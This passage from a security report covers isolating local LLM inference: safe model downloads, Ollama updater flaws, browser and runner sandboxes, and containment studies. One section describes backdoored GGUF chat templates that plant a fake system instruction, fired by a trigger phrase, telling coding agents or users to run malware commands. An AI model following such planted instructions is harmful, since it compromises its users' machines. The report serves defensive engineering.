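The safest approach is never to let text from outside choose a path. In the divided application, the broker could add a model like this:

1. The downloader fetches the manifest and reports each part's digest and size. The broker rejects any digest that isn't exactly 64 hexadecimal digits and any size above its limit.
2. The broker creates an empty file in a staging folder, under a random name that it picks itself. It tells the operating system to fail if that name already exists.
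3. The broker passes the downloader a descriptor for this file and sets a maximum file size, so that an endless reply can't fill the disk.
4. After the downloader has exited, the broker makes the file read-only, calculates its hash and compares it with the digest. If they differ, it deletes the file.
5. The broker makes sure that all the data has reached the disk, then renames the file into the model store, with the calculated hash as its name.

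Renaming is atomic, so other programs can access either no model or a complete one. This works only if the staging folder and the model store are on the same file system. Otherwise the broker has to copy the file, and a crash during copying can leave part of a model under its final name. Requests to delete a model, like requests to load one, should never contain a path.

Some components do have to accept file names. The note-taking application's writer, for example, might have to save `Shopping/Saturday.md` in the notes folder. Rejecting names that contain `..` isn't enough, because `Shopping` could be a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another folder. Another program could even create the link just after the writer has checked. Linux can look up the whole path beneath a folder that the writer has already opened, and refuse any step that leads outside that folder. The kernel checks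 each step as it takes it, leaving an attacker no gap between the check and the use of the path. Go, the language of Ollama's server, has had a similar feature since version 1.24.

Even if the file-writing component can only write inside the notes folder, a malicious request could still overwrite every note there. The component should therefore accept changes only to the note that the user is editing. It can save the new version as a temporary file in the same folder, keep a copy of the old version, and then rename the new file over the original. If the computer crashes halfway, the user still has the old note.

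### The Ollama for Windows updater

An updater can replace the whole application, including the broker and the code that sets up the sandbox. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, disclosed two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater on 29 April 2026.

**CVE-2026-42248** is a missing signature check. The updater called a function to verify each download, but on Windows this function reported success for every file. The macOS version checked signatures.

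CVE-2026-42249 is another vulnerability caused by an unchecked path. The updater named its staging folder after the ETag, a label web servers send to identify a file's version. A malicious ETag could make the updater save a program anywhere the user could write, including the folder of programs that Windows starts at login.

The two flaws are worse together. According to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*, the updater was supposed to delete any file that failed the signature check. Since no file failed, a planted program stayed in place and ran at each login. The missing check alone could also let an attacker's installer run, but The Hacker News notes that the next genuine update would overwrite it. Ollama installs updates silently by default, so the user probably wouldn't notice.

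To use either flaw, an attacker has to control the reply to Ollama's update request. *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) says an attacker could easily do this on hotel or conference Wi-Fi. But Bartłomiej Dmitruk of Striga, who found the flaws, told Help Net Security that the attacker would have to compromise the update server, change settings on the user's computer, or intercept the encrypted connection with a forged certificate. Hartmann probably overstates the danger, because a stranger on the same Wi-Fi normally can't get a certificate that the computer will accept.

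Ollama's developers merged a fix on 11 May 2026. Hartmann explains that the updater now uses Windows to verify the signature and accepts only files signed by Ollama Inc. The updater also names the staging folder after a hash of the ETag, which can't contain dots or slashes, and checks that the final path is inside the staging area.

Version 0.23.3 contains the fix, according to a copy of Ollama's release notes in repo1.dso.mil's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*. The fix is listed there as "harden update flows", without either CVE number, so a user reading the notes wouldn't know that the release fixed a serious flaw. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* lists version 0.40.15 on 6 November 2026, so an up-to-date installation should be safe from both flaws.

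CERT Polska's advisory confirms the flaws only in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 and doesn't name a fixed version. Striga found the same code in every release up to 0.22.0, and Hartmann extends the range to 0.23.2. Windows users should therefore replace anything older than 0.23.3. Some will have to update by hand, because Dmitruk advised turning off automatic downloads until a fix came out. Ollama also warned users in its notes that version 0.17.1 wouldn't update itself to 0.17.4.

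### A separate identity for the updater

Tests that use only genuine updates can't detect a signature check that accepts every file, so developers also need to test the updater with an unsigned file, an altered file, and a file validly signed by another company. The updater should check the signature again just before installation. The Hacker News reports that Ollama ran the waiting installer at the next start without a second check, which gave other programs time to replace it. The updater should also refuse versions older than the installed one, or an attacker could send a genuine old release with known flaws.

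None of this helps if other programs can change the application's files directly. Hartmann's instructions for blocking the updater show that Ollama for Windows is installed in the user's folder, where any program the user runs can normally replace it. The developer can prevent this by making a separate account the owner of the program files and running only the updater under that account. Then neither a hijacked user interface nor a model process whose sandbox has failed can change the application.

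However, a flaw in this updater would do more damage. Ollama's flaws gave an attacker the rights of one user, but the same flaws in a service with administrator's rights would have given them control of the whole computer. The updater should therefore be small and accept only two requests, to check for an update and to install it. It must also keep the address of the update server in a file that only its own account can change. Ollama's updater let an environment variable override the address. In an updater with extra rights, this would let any program that could set the variable choose where updates came from.

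### Templates that ask for commands

An attacker can also skip the file paths and use the model's output to persuade a person or an agent to run a command. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), an article on the website of the security project Malspark, reports finding models that do this. A scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found five repositories, from two accounts, that contained malicious GGUF models. According to the article, these models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day.

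| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | 2 | 3 |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| Target | People who copy commands from a chat | Coding agents that can run commands |
| What the template adds | An order to begin every answer with a certain command | A fake system instruction to download and run a script |
| When it acts | In every conversation, once armed | When the user's message contains "What is" |
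| Malicious program | In the model file, after the last tensor | On a website |

The downloads by account and the trigger phrase come from ThreatRoundup's summary of the research, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of a GGUF file that its directory lists, so they ignored the Windows program at the end of the Mir2k files. The command in the model's answers would extract and start this program, which could steal browser passwords, record what the user typed and give the attacker remote control. Mir2k first published the models with clean templates and added the malicious templates on 26 November. Anyone who downloaded the files before that date had the hidden program but not the text that would lead them to run it.

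Neither template exploits a bug, so a restricted template engine doesn't block either one. Loading the models did no harm by itself, because a user had to paste the command or give an agent permission to run it. The number of infected computers is unknown, and a download doesn't necessarily come from a new user.

The evidence beyond Malspark is limited. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) checked Hugging Face on 29 November and found all five repositories disabled. It also found a timdedid model, with 173 downloads, still available from Ollama's registry. The model's hash matched a malicious file in Malspark's analysis. These findings confirm that the models existed and suggest that Hugging Face took the report seriously, but KIberblick didn't analyse the file. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, reports that downloads had reached 2,807 by the time of the removal, but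 otherwise relies on Malspark.

Pillar Security (2025) had already shown that a GGUF template could hold hidden instructions that stay inactive until a certain prompt appears. It also warned that a repository's web page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. Pillar Security informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither classed this as a vulnerability in its platform.

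*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) counts 226,310 GGUF repositories in the scan, so the five malicious ones were about one in 45,000. But the scan probably missed subtler templates, such as one that occasionally recommends a fraudulent website. Attackers also have simpler methods. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that told users to run a script, which installed a password stealer. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated this number. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports a later campaign that told people to paste a command into Windows.

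The application can make the template attacks harder:

- It can use its own reviewed template for each common type of model and ignore the one in the file.
- Its importer can copy only the tensors and metadata into a new file, which leaves out anything hidden at the end. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does this too.
- It can treat a changed file as a new model, so that a template altered after publication needs a new review.
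- It can keep models under a separate account. The Mir2k command searched the user's own folders for the model file, so it would have found nothing.

An attacker could get around the last measure by having the command download the program from a website. Once a user has pasted a command into a terminal, no part of the application can stop it.

### A request to change a setting

Suppose a laptop has an assistant that can change system settings. Its model runs in an isolated process, and a daemon with administrator rights makes the changes. The user asks the assistant to save battery power, and the model sends the daemon a request to turn the screen off after 5 minutes instead of 15. The daemon has to allow this without letting a malicious model do much else.

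**Passing text to a shell.** The simplest daemon adds the model's answer to the end of a command and passes the result to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. This works if the answer is "5", but shells give some characters a special meaning. A semicolon, for example, ends one command and starts another, so an answer containing a semicolon can add any command, and the daemon will run it with administrator's rights. Filtering out special characters is risky because there are many of them, and missing one is enough to let a command through.

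Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama MCP Server execAsync Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes this kind of mistake in a program that connects Ollama to other tools. The program put unchecked text from a request into a system command, and the organization published the flaw in January without a fix. Sen and colleagues count two similar flaws in LocalAI, which passed names from its configuration files to the function that starts programs.

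The daemon can avoid the shell by starting the settings program directly and passing "5" as a separate argument. A semicolon is then ordinary text. But if the model can supply all the arguments, an attacker can still use every feature of that program.

**A fixed list of typed actions.** The daemon can instead accept only actions that its developer has defined, each with values of a fixed type and range. For example, the model process might send "action 3, value 5". The daemon looks up action 3, which sets how many minutes the screen stays on, checks that 5 is a whole number from 1 to 60, and calls its own function to change the setting. A hijacked model process can then make the screen turn off after one minute or stay on for an hour, which is annoying but easy to reverse. It could also send the request thousands of times, so the daemon needs to limit how often it accepts one.

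The daemon also has to check whether the user is allowed to make the change. If a guest's assistant requests something only an administrator may do, and the daemon relies on its own rights to do it, the daemon is a confused deputy even though the request is valid.

Typed actions give less protection when a correctly formatted value can still do harm. Suppose another action sets the computer's DNS server, which an attacker could use to send the user to fake websites. The attacker's server has a valid address too, so a format check won't reject it. The daemon could offer a numbered list of three well-known servers instead of accepting any address. Some actions are too general for any format check to make them safe. An action that writes any text to any file is typed, but an attacker could use it to add a program that runs at login.

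**User approval of the exact change.** The daemon can hold the request while a window asks the user to approve it. For the DNS server, the window might show:

> DNS server: change from 192.168.1.1 to 203.0.113.5?

The confirmation window should show the old and new values from the checked request, not the model's explanation of it. The window also has to belong to a process that the model can't control, or the attacker could change the text or press the button. When the user agrees, the daemon carries out the stored request once. If the model had to send the request again, it could send a different one.

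Approval protects only users who understand what they are approving. The malware in the fake Privacy Filter repository got administrator rights through the standard Windows permission prompt. That prompt shows the name of the program requesting them but not what the program will do with them, and someone who thinks they are installing an AI model has little reason to refuse. People also stop reading prompts that appear too often, so the assistant should ask about the DNS server but probably not about the screen delay.

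| Design | What a malicious model can still do |
|---|---|
| Text passed to a shell | Run any command with the daemon's rights |
| One program with separate arguments | Use any feature of that program |
| Typed actions | Choose any permitted action and value |
| Typed actions with user approval | Make any permitted change that the user accepts |

### Agents that need a shell

A coding agent needs more than a short list of allowed actions, because it has to run build tools and tests that its developer couldn't predict. Asking the user to approve each command soon produces too many prompts. Approving a command such as "run the tests" also gives little protection if the agent has just rewritten the tests.

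It is better to give the agent a shell in a second sandbox, separate from the model process. This sandbox contains a copy of the project but no passwords or keys, and it can contact only the servers that supply the project's software packages. When the agent finishes, the user sees which lines it changed, and the file-writing component copies the changes the user approves into the real project.

If a compromised model's output directed such an agent to fetch the script, the download would fail because the attacker's website isn't on the list of allowed sites. The attacker could still have the agent add a harmful line to the project, and that line would run with the user's full rights the next time the user started the program outside the sandbox. The user has a fair chance of noticing the line if the agent changed twenty lines, but not if it changed two thousand.

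## How browsers and local model runners isolate inference

Firefox and Chrome most closely resemble the divided note-taking application. Both load models in a separate process with reduced rights, while a more trusted process downloads the files. Browser developers already had most of the sandboxing tools they needed, because they have sandboxed web pages for years. They also choose nearly all the models themselves. Local runners such as llama.cpp and Ollama load whatever file the user picks, which is more dangerous, yet most of them restrict the loading process much less.

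### Firefox's JavaScript and WebAssembly process

Firefox's older inference process contains a JavaScript engine, so it can run inference libraries built for web pages, such as wllama, a version of llama.cpp compiled to WebAssembly. Mozilla's *Architecture* explains that these libraries need a lot of memory and processor time. Android may kill a process that uses too much, and if inference runs in its own process, the user loses a summary rather than the whole browser. Mozilla also wants the libraries to run with as few privileges as possible.

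A false length in a GGUF file would do limited harm in wllama, because the attacker would have to escape the WebAssembly module and then the process. But the same process can run native builds of llama.cpp and of ONNX Runtime, an engine for ONNX models. An attacker who exploits one of those would only have to escape the process.

Firefox downloads the WebAssembly engines separately to keep the browser download small. The main process checks each engine against a hash from Mozilla before passing it on. Models come from allowed sources, including Mozilla's site and certain Hugging Face accounts. For model files, Mozilla describes only a record of version and size, which Firefox uses to tell whether its stored copy is current.

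When the inference process needs a model, the main process replies with a file path, and the inference process opens that file in Firefox's private storage. This avoids copying gigabytes between processes, but the inference process must keep permission to open files there. Another engine in the same process sends prompts to a server, so the process also needs some route to the network, and each engine added to it can add to the permissions it needs.

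### HWInference

Firefox's newer design, HWInference, is for native code that uses a GPU or another accelerator. According to Mozilla's *HWInference*, it runs parakeet.cpp, a speech recognition library, and llama.cpp if a setting is on. ONNX Runtime should be added later. HWInference runs no JavaScript. It receives text or audio, runs a model on it and returns the result.

The sandbox for Firefox's HWInference process resembles that of its GPU process but blocks access to the display, fonts and other resources used only for drawing. On macOS, HWInference has its own sandbox profile. On Linux and Windows, it shares the general policy for Firefox's helper processes, so Mozilla can't tighten that policy for inference without affecting the others. Mozilla hopes to make the macOS version a separate program that can't turn data in memory into runnable code. JavaScript engines need that ability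 for speed, but attackers can also use it.

An earlier version of Mozilla's page describes a single HWInference process, which every web page's process shared. Speech recognition was its only use. Mozilla has since added text generation for the browser's own features and split HWInference in two:

- **The content process** serves web pages. It receives messages directly from processes that run websites' code, any of which an attacker may have hijacked.
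- **The browser process** serves Firefox's own features. It holds prompts and page text from every site those features handle.

With a single process, a malicious page that exploited a flaw in the speech code could have read text from the user's other pages. Both processes have the same sandbox, so the protection comes entirely from keeping the data in separate memory. Each process also has its own limit on restarts after crashes, so a web page that keeps crashing the content process can't use up the restarts that Firefox's own features depend on.

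This still isolates less than one process per client would. All websites that use speech recognition share the content process, so an attacker who hijacked it from one site might be able to capture audio from another. Mozilla notes that it could divide the work further, by site or by feature. GPU memory is a likely reason for using only two processes.

### How a model reaches HWInference

Suppose a web page asks Firefox to install French speech recognition:

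1. The page sends the content process the language code "fr" and the number of its window. It can't name a model or a file.
2. The content process finds the matching model in a table compiled into Firefox. It sends the main process the model's identifier, the window number and the identity of the web page's process.
3. The main process looks up the exact source, revision and file name in the same table. An unknown identifier ends the request.
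4. The main process checks that the window belongs to that web page's process. Otherwise a hijacked page could make the permission prompt appear on another site's tab.
5. If the model isn't already on the computer, Firefox asks the user. The main process downloads the model only if the user agrees.
6. To load the model, HWInference receives a file descriptor from the main process and can map the file without copying it.

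The check in step 4 relies on the content process to pass on the web page's identity, so an attacker who had hijacked that process could presumably send a false identity. The attacker could still request only models from the compiled-in table, so the worst result is probably a misleading prompt or an unwanted download of a genuine model.

The feature that requests a model also chooses the device, and the default is the CPU. This default doesn't protect the graphics driver. In the process for Firefox's own features, HWInference starts every accelerator it finds to check which ones work, and the sandbox has to allow that. An attacker who took over the process through a CPU-only model could therefore still send requests to the driver.

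### Chrome's on-device model service

Chrome's model service runs Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google that takes up several gigabytes. *Looking Inside Chromium's On-Device AI Stack* (2026), by an engineer at Island, which makes a Chromium-based browser, explains that Chrome downloads the model when a website first uses a feature that needs it. Microsoft Edge, also based on Chromium, uses Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini for the same summarizing feature. The engine that runs Gemini Nano is not open source, so outsiders can read the sandbox's code but not the engine's.

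The Island engineer saw the engine crash many times. Each time, Chrome could start a new process and keep running, so reliability alone justifies the separate process.

Only Chrome's main process may ask the service to load a model, and it passes in files it has already opened. In an older revision of Chromium's definition of this interface, most of these files were read-only, but the one with the weights was writable. The developers wrote in a comment that it should be read-only too. A hijacked service could have used the writable file to alter the model for later sessions.

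Chrome prepares the process before any model file reaches it. On Linux, the steps are:

1. Chrome copies a special parent process that has no sandbox, as Chromium's launcher code explains. The parent exists only for this purpose and holds no browsing data, but its copies share the same memory layout, which weakens address randomization.
2. The new process loads the inference engine and the graphics drivers. If the engine fails to load, Chromium's start-up code ends the process.
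3. It starts the helper that opens a fixed list of files for it.
4. It turns on the system call filter.
5. It connects to the main process and can then receive a model.

Loading the drivers in step 2 can start extra threads. Chromium normally turns on a sandbox while a process has only one thread, but its Linux sandbox code makes an exception for the GPU process and the model service. The sandbox filter must then cover all of the process's threads at once.

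The model service has the same system-call filter as the GPU process, except that Chromium also lets it resize blocks of mapped memory. After turning on a filter in a GPU or web-page process, Chromium attempts a forbidden system call to check that the call fails, but it skips this test in the model service.

Even inference on the CPU can require changes to the sandbox. Chromium's *ondevice* records a change that let the model service read a small file listing the active processor cores, because XNNPACK, a library for running models on the CPU, needed it. The developers wrote a separate version of the sandbox preparation for the model service so that the GPU process would not also get this permission.

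### Chrome's outdated sandbox table

Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform* lists the model service as having no sandbox on Android and on Linux other than ChromeOS. Chromium's developers use this table to rate a flaw's severity by the platform with the weakest sandbox. If the table is right, a flaw in the model engine on an ordinary Linux desktop would give an attacker all the user's rights.

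The table is probably wrong about Linux. It was last updated for Chrome 128, from August 2024, and it lists the model service as sandboxed. Another revision has the same version number but a different entry for the GPU process, so somebody edited the table without changing its date.

Chromium's code, however, suggests that Chrome sandboxes the model service on Linux unless somebody starts the browser with a switch that turns sandboxing off. The model service uses neither of the two types on the list of unsandboxed types, so the start-up code applies the sandbox described above. Testing a running copy would be stronger evidence than reading the code. Part of that test is easy on Linux, because each process has a status file that shows whether a seccomp filter is active.

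How model loading is isolated on Android is less clear. Chromium's Android code includes a version of the service that passes the work to Android's own interfaces for on-device models. Where Chrome uses this version, Android loads the model, so the safety of loading depends on how Android isolates that work.

### Trusted models and untrusted prompts

Chromium's list of sandbox types describes the model service's sandbox as one for "trustworthy models that may process untrustworthy inputs". Google is mainly guarding against a web page whose text exploits the engine, not a malicious model file. Mozilla makes much the same assumption for Firefox, since it decides where the browser's models come from.

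Chromium's guidelines for large models apply its general "rule of 2", under which code may combine at most two of three risks: untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges. An inference engine in C++ that reads web pages already has the first two, so it must run in a sandbox. The guidelines make an exception for text that the program only splits into tokens, which they don't count as complex input, unlike images, audio and video.

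The guidelines also state that passing untrusted data through a model doesn't make it safe. If a browser uses a model to detect fraudulent web pages, a page's author can include text that makes the model classify the page as legitimate, so the browser can't treat that result as proof that the page is safe. Chromium's developers must either parse the model's output in a sandboxed process or limit it to simple types, such as a list of numbers. The guidelines warn that a model serving several purposes may leak traces of earlier inputs, so each use needs its own session.

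Developers may treat a model as being as safe as Chrome's own code if Chrome can verify where the model came from, for example because it arrived through Chrome's updater. They then decide where to run the model based on what it does and what data it reads. The model's output is still untrusted if any of its input was.

The exception is reasonable for Google, which trains the model and controls the updater. It doesn't fit the note-taking application, whose user downloads a GGUF file from a forum. A developer who copied Chrome's sandbox for that application would be relying on it to contain an untrusted model file, a threat Google mostly avoids by choosing the model.

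One Chrome feature, the experimental WebNN, accepts models from any website. The website describes a neural network through a series of function calls, and Chrome passes the network to ONNX Runtime on recent versions of Windows 11, to Core ML on macOS, or to Google's LiteRT or TFLite on Linux and Android. The website never supplies a model file, so there is no GGUF parser to attack, but it chooses the operations and tensor sizes. The guidelines require a trusted process to limit which operations such a model can use. According to Island, WebNN models run in Chrome's general GPU process instead of the model service. The GPU process also draws the user's web pages, so a successful attack there could expose what is on the screen.

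### llama.cpp's security policy

llama.cpp has no sandbox of its own. It would be hard to add one to the library, because the restrictions would also apply to the application that contains it. llama.cpp therefore leaves isolation to the people who run it. The policy tells users who can't isolate their models to avoid llama-server and the RPC server and to check the hash of anything they download. A desktop application that starts llama-server without a sandbox goes against this advice.

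In January 2026, the developer ngxson proposed narrowing what the project considers a vulnerability, and another developer approved the change on 11 January (ngxson, *security*, 2026). The proposal has no written explanation, but the policy in the later build b8064 suggests one. Volunteers maintain the project on a "reasonable-effort basis" and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw. They require a working demonstration of each flaw and reject reports written entirely by AI.

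That version of the policy accepts reports about the core library, ggml, the Python GGUF reader and llama-server. For llama-server, it excludes the web interface, experimental features, bugs that only cause a denial of service, and features the project doesn't recommend in untrusted environments. The policy gives router mode as an example of the last group, so developers shouldn't rely on its separate model processes as a security boundary. The separate quantizing tool and the main conversion script aren't on the list, although both read model files.

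The policy is ambiguous about the most important case, memory errors in the GGUF parser. The parser is part of ggml, so these errors seem to be covered, but the policy also excludes the dangers of running untrusted models. The developers have fixed such errors before, including the two integer overflows in the main parsing function, so an application's developer can expect fixes for the parser.

### Ollama's server and runner

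Ollama runs its server and runners under the same account and doesn't sandbox the runners. An attacker who hijacks a runner can therefore do nearly everything the server can, including changing every model in the store and contacting other machines. The server also reads some model files itself, as the crashes and the memory leak showed.

The account Ollama runs under matters more than the split between its server and runner processes. On Linux, the recommended service runs under the `ollama` account, which can't open the user's private files. This is still true with a GPU, because the installer gives that account permission to use the graphics device. On Windows and macOS, Ollama normally runs under the logged-in user's account, so a hijacked runner can read and change that user's documents.

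The standard Linux service file uses none of systemd's sandbox options. An administrator can add some, such as the one that hides home folders, but not those that would block downloads or hide the GPU.

### llamafile, RamaLama and Docker Model Runner

llamafile combines llama.cpp and, if the publisher wants, a model's weights in one program that runs on several operating systems. In its releases up to 2025, llamafile restricted itself on Linux with a system call filter. The command-line version could normally read files but couldn't write them or use the network. The server could accept connections but could no longer open files once it had started. This worked only without a GPU. If llamafile used one, it left the filter off, because the graphics driver needs many of the calls that the filter would block. A user who turned on the GPU to get faster answers therefore lost the whole sandbox.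 Anyone using a newer release should check whether the filter is still there.

A self-imposed filter can protect a user who opens a stranger's GGUF file with a genuine copy of llamafile. It doesn't protect a user who runs a stranger's llamafile, because that file is itself a program and its publisher can leave the filter out.

RamaLama runs an engine such as llama.cpp in a container, normally without administrator rights. As of 2025, it shared the model with the container as a read-only file and deleted anything else in the container when the session ended. Its `run` command was designed to give the container no network access. These settings avoid most of the common container mistakes without requiring the user to know about them. If the computer has a GPU, RamaLama picks a container image for that brand and gives the container access to the device. The model process can then reach the GPU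 driver, but its file restrictions stay in place. Users can turn the container off with one option.

In Docker Desktop, the version for Windows and macOS, Docker Model Runner runs its inference engine directly on the computer, not in a container. Docker's containers run inside a Linux virtual machine on those systems, and on a Mac that virtual machine can't use Apple's graphics interface, so a containerized model would be much slower. As of 2025, Docker's restrictions on the engine's process removed only selected rights. People who choose Docker Model Runner because they associate Docker with isolation may get less isolation than they expect.

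### mistral.rs

mistral.rs, an inference engine written in Rust, has a detailed sandbox that doesn't cover the engine. It covers the Python programs that a model writes and runs as a tool. According to mistral.rs's *Sandbox*, the aim is to contain a confused or manipulated model whose code might delete files, send out data or use up the computer's memory. The developers advise anyone who needs strong protection to isolate mistral.rs itself with a container or virtual machine, a separate account and a restricted network. A malicious model file that hijacked the engine would already be outside the Python sandbox, with the rights of the user who started mistral.rs.

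The Python sandbox uses many of the Linux controls that would suit a model process. It removes secrets from the environment, and Landlock lets the program read system folders but write only to its working folder. By default, a program gets 2 GB of memory and 300 seconds of processor time. The system call filter is weaker than the one recommended above because it blocks only the calls on a list and allows all others.

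How much of this a user gets depends on how they start mistral.rs:

- **From the command line**, the sandbox is on by default under Linux and macOS. On other systems, mistral.rs prints a warning and runs the code without it.
- **From a Python program**, the sandbox is off unless the developer supplies a policy.
- **On macOS**, the limits on memory, processor time and number of processes have no effect. To apply them, mistral.rs would have to copy its own process while several threads were running, which its developers chose to avoid.

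The default network setting is meant to allow connections only within the same computer, but its effect also varies by system. On Linux, the program normally gets its own private network, so it can't reach the user's other local servers. macOS doesn't provide one, so the program can contact any server on the machine, perhaps including an Ollama server with no password. On a Linux system that blocks user namespaces, the default appears to allow even internet access, because nothing else in the sandbox blocks ordinary connections. Turning off all network access avoids both problems, because the system call filter or the macOS profile then enforces the block.

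Even then, web searches work if the user has turned them on, because the mistral.rs server performs them outside the sandbox. A manipulated model could read a file with its Python program and put the contents into a search query.

### Comparing the designs

The rows for llamafile, RamaLama and Docker Model Runner describe their 2025 releases.

| Software | Where it parses the file | Who supplies the file | Default sandbox | With a GPU |
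|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, older process | Inference process, partly inside WebAssembly | Sources that Mozilla allows | Process with reduced rights | Native engines are moving to HWInference |
| Firefox HWInference | One of two native processes | Sources that Mozilla allows | Similar to the GPU process, without display access | Same sandbox, which allows the driver |
| Chrome's model service | Separate process | Google | Same as the GPU process | Same sandbox, which allows the driver |
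| llama.cpp | Any program that includes it | The user | None | No change |
| Ollama | Server and runner | The user | None, but a separate account on Linux | The account can use the GPU |
| llamafile | Its only process | The user, or the publisher of the llamafile | System call filter on Linux | No filter |
| RamaLama | Container | The user | Container | Container with access to the GPU |
| Docker Model Runner (Desktop) | Process outside any container | The user | Some rights removed | Designed around GPU access |
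| mistral.rs | Engine process | The user | None for the engine | No change |

The two browsers have the strongest sandboxes in the table, even though they load the safest files. Google and Mozilla have security teams and a sandbox they can reuse, and any web page could exploit a flaw in their engines. Smaller teams build the local runners, and their users mostly want a new model to work on whatever graphics card they own.

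RamaLama is the closest to a ready-made option for trying a stranger's GGUF file today, particularly on the CPU. HWInference is a better starting point for a developer building a new application, because its source code is public, it runs llama.cpp, and it receives models as files that are already open. The developer would have to replace Mozilla's list of models with files that the user picks. They should also give each model its own process, because Mozilla's two-way split relies on the models being trustworthy.

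## How much damage isolation contains, and what it costs

A developer can list what a sandbox forbids without checking that it works. *Caleta* (2026), a paper on a system for reproducible local inference, sensibly proposes that a program shouldn't report a setting as a sandbox until a test has shown that it blocks an outgoing connection and refuses an attempt to use a forbidden resource. Caleta doesn't meet this standard yet, because its developers leave containment to future work.

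There are few public tests of sandboxed engines loading malicious model files. Sen and colleagues describe recent proposals for sandboxing language-model applications as "largely unevaluated in practice". The best evidence therefore comes from known flaws in local AI software and from studies of similar programs.

### Known model-file flaws

Sen and colleagues counted 25 vulnerabilities that a model file can trigger, but didn't test how many a sandbox would contain. The following table is an inference from where the faulty code would run in the divided application. It assumes a model process with no access to files, the network or a GPU.

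| Kind of flaw | Number | Result in the model process | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption in llama.cpp | 11 | The attacker controls only that process | No other component parses the file |
| False metadata in Ollama | 7 | Only that process crashes | The server stops parsing metadata itself |
| Code inside model content | 3 | The code runs without files or a network | Pickle loading and template rendering happen there |
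| File handling in Ollama's registry code | 4 | Not contained | None, because the importer has to write files |

A restricted model process could therefore contain up to 21 of the 25 flaws, or 84%. The share falls if the developer leaves some parsing outside that process. If Ollama's developers sandboxed only the runner, the seven metadata flaws would still crash the server, and the sandbox would contain 14 flaws, or 56%. An application that renders chat templates in its user interface would leave one more flaw uncontained. Using llama.cpp's parser for previews in the main process would be worse still, since an attacker could then trigger many of the 11 memory errors there.

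The benefit of isolation also varies by flaw. Of the 11 memory errors, Sen and colleagues class five as heap overflows and three as integer overflows in size calculations, the kinds most likely to give an attacker control. Another is a null pointer error, which normally crashes the program without giving an attacker control, so isolation protects the user's unsaved work but probably has no takeover to prevent. Two of the seven Ollama flaws allow a file to trigger unlimited memory use, so containing them also requires a memory limit on the isolated process.

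At least one of the four registry flaws is rated critical. The divided application's restricted downloader would stop attacks that use a false file path. It should also send each login token only to the registry that issued it, to prevent token theft.

### FreePart

*FreePart* (Ahad, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested process isolation against working attacks. Its tool, also called FreePart, automatically divides image-processing and machine-learning programs. It sorts the library functions a program calls into four types: loading, processing, displaying and storing data. Each type runs in its own process, with a seccomp filter that allows only the system calls those functions need. The main program keeps its settings and private data in a fifth process.

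In tests on 23 programs, FreePart confined every attack to the process it hit. The attacks were built from 18 published flaws. One of the programs steered a drone that follows an object. A crafted image crashed only the process that loaded it, so the user could still land the drone. Another attack, meant to make the drone fly away from the object by changing its speed from 0.3 to −0.3, failed because the program kept the speed in the main process.

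These results support isolation in general more than any particular sandbox for local AI. The attacks exploited flaws in libraries such as OpenCV and TensorFlow, not in a GGUF parser, and the researchers classify nine of them as denial of service. The researchers also assume that the attacker can't compromise the operating system, and they describe no attack on FreePart's own messages.

FreePart's filter may also have a weakness. Some library functions need extra system calls the first time they run, so FreePart runs these functions once before it applies the full restrictions. This is safe only if the first run uses harmless data. If a model process loaded the user's file before applying the full restrictions, a malicious file could use the extra system calls.

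### Browser flaws that a sandbox would confine

Chromium's developers faced a similar question in 2008, when most browsers still ran as one process. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) examined 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the previous year. For each flaw, they worked out which part of Chromium would have had the same one. Chromium's rendering engine interprets web pages inside a sandbox. Its browser kernel (unrelated to the operating system's kernel) handles files, passwords and the network with the user's rights.

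| Part of Chromium | All flaws | Flaws that let an attacker run code |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering engine | 87 | 38 |
| Browser kernel | 33 | 11 |
| Unclassified | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

The sandbox would have confined 38 of the 54 most serious flaws, or 70.4%. As in the OpenSSH study, the researchers judged this by where the faulty code would run and did not try each attack. All three researchers worked for Google at the time. They also counted a flaw as confined if the attacker couldn't reach the user's files, even though a hijacked rendering engine could still read the cookies and saved passwords for every website.

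Eight of the 11 code-execution flaws in the browser kernel came from passing unchecked input to the operating system. Barth and colleagues concluded that more sandboxing wouldn't have helped, because the browser has to make those system calls somewhere. Ollama's file-path flaws are similar. Once a developer has isolated the parser, the remaining serious flaws are mostly in code that acts on requests. Local AI software has an advantage because a broker with a handful of message types can be short enough for someone to read in full, whereas Chromium's browser kernel had about 700,000 lines of code.

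The researchers also tried one real attack, using a flaw they discovered after building the sandbox. Chromium's XML parser would fetch any address named in a document, including that of a file on the user's disk. The browser kernel refused to read the file, because pages from the web aren't allowed to request local files. It did fetch pages from other websites, because it couldn't tell those requests from normal ones, such as requests for images. A broker has the same limitation, so what a hijacked model process can do depends on which requests the broker normally accepts.

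### One malicious file in four designs

Suppose the user of the note-taking application loads the GGUF file with the false length, then asks for a summary of a note about a job offer. Assume the attack on the parser always works.

| Design | Can read | Can change | What remains after a restart | Needed to reach everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single process | All notes, the synchronization token and most of the user's files | The same files | Any program the attacker added to the login list | Nothing for the user's files |
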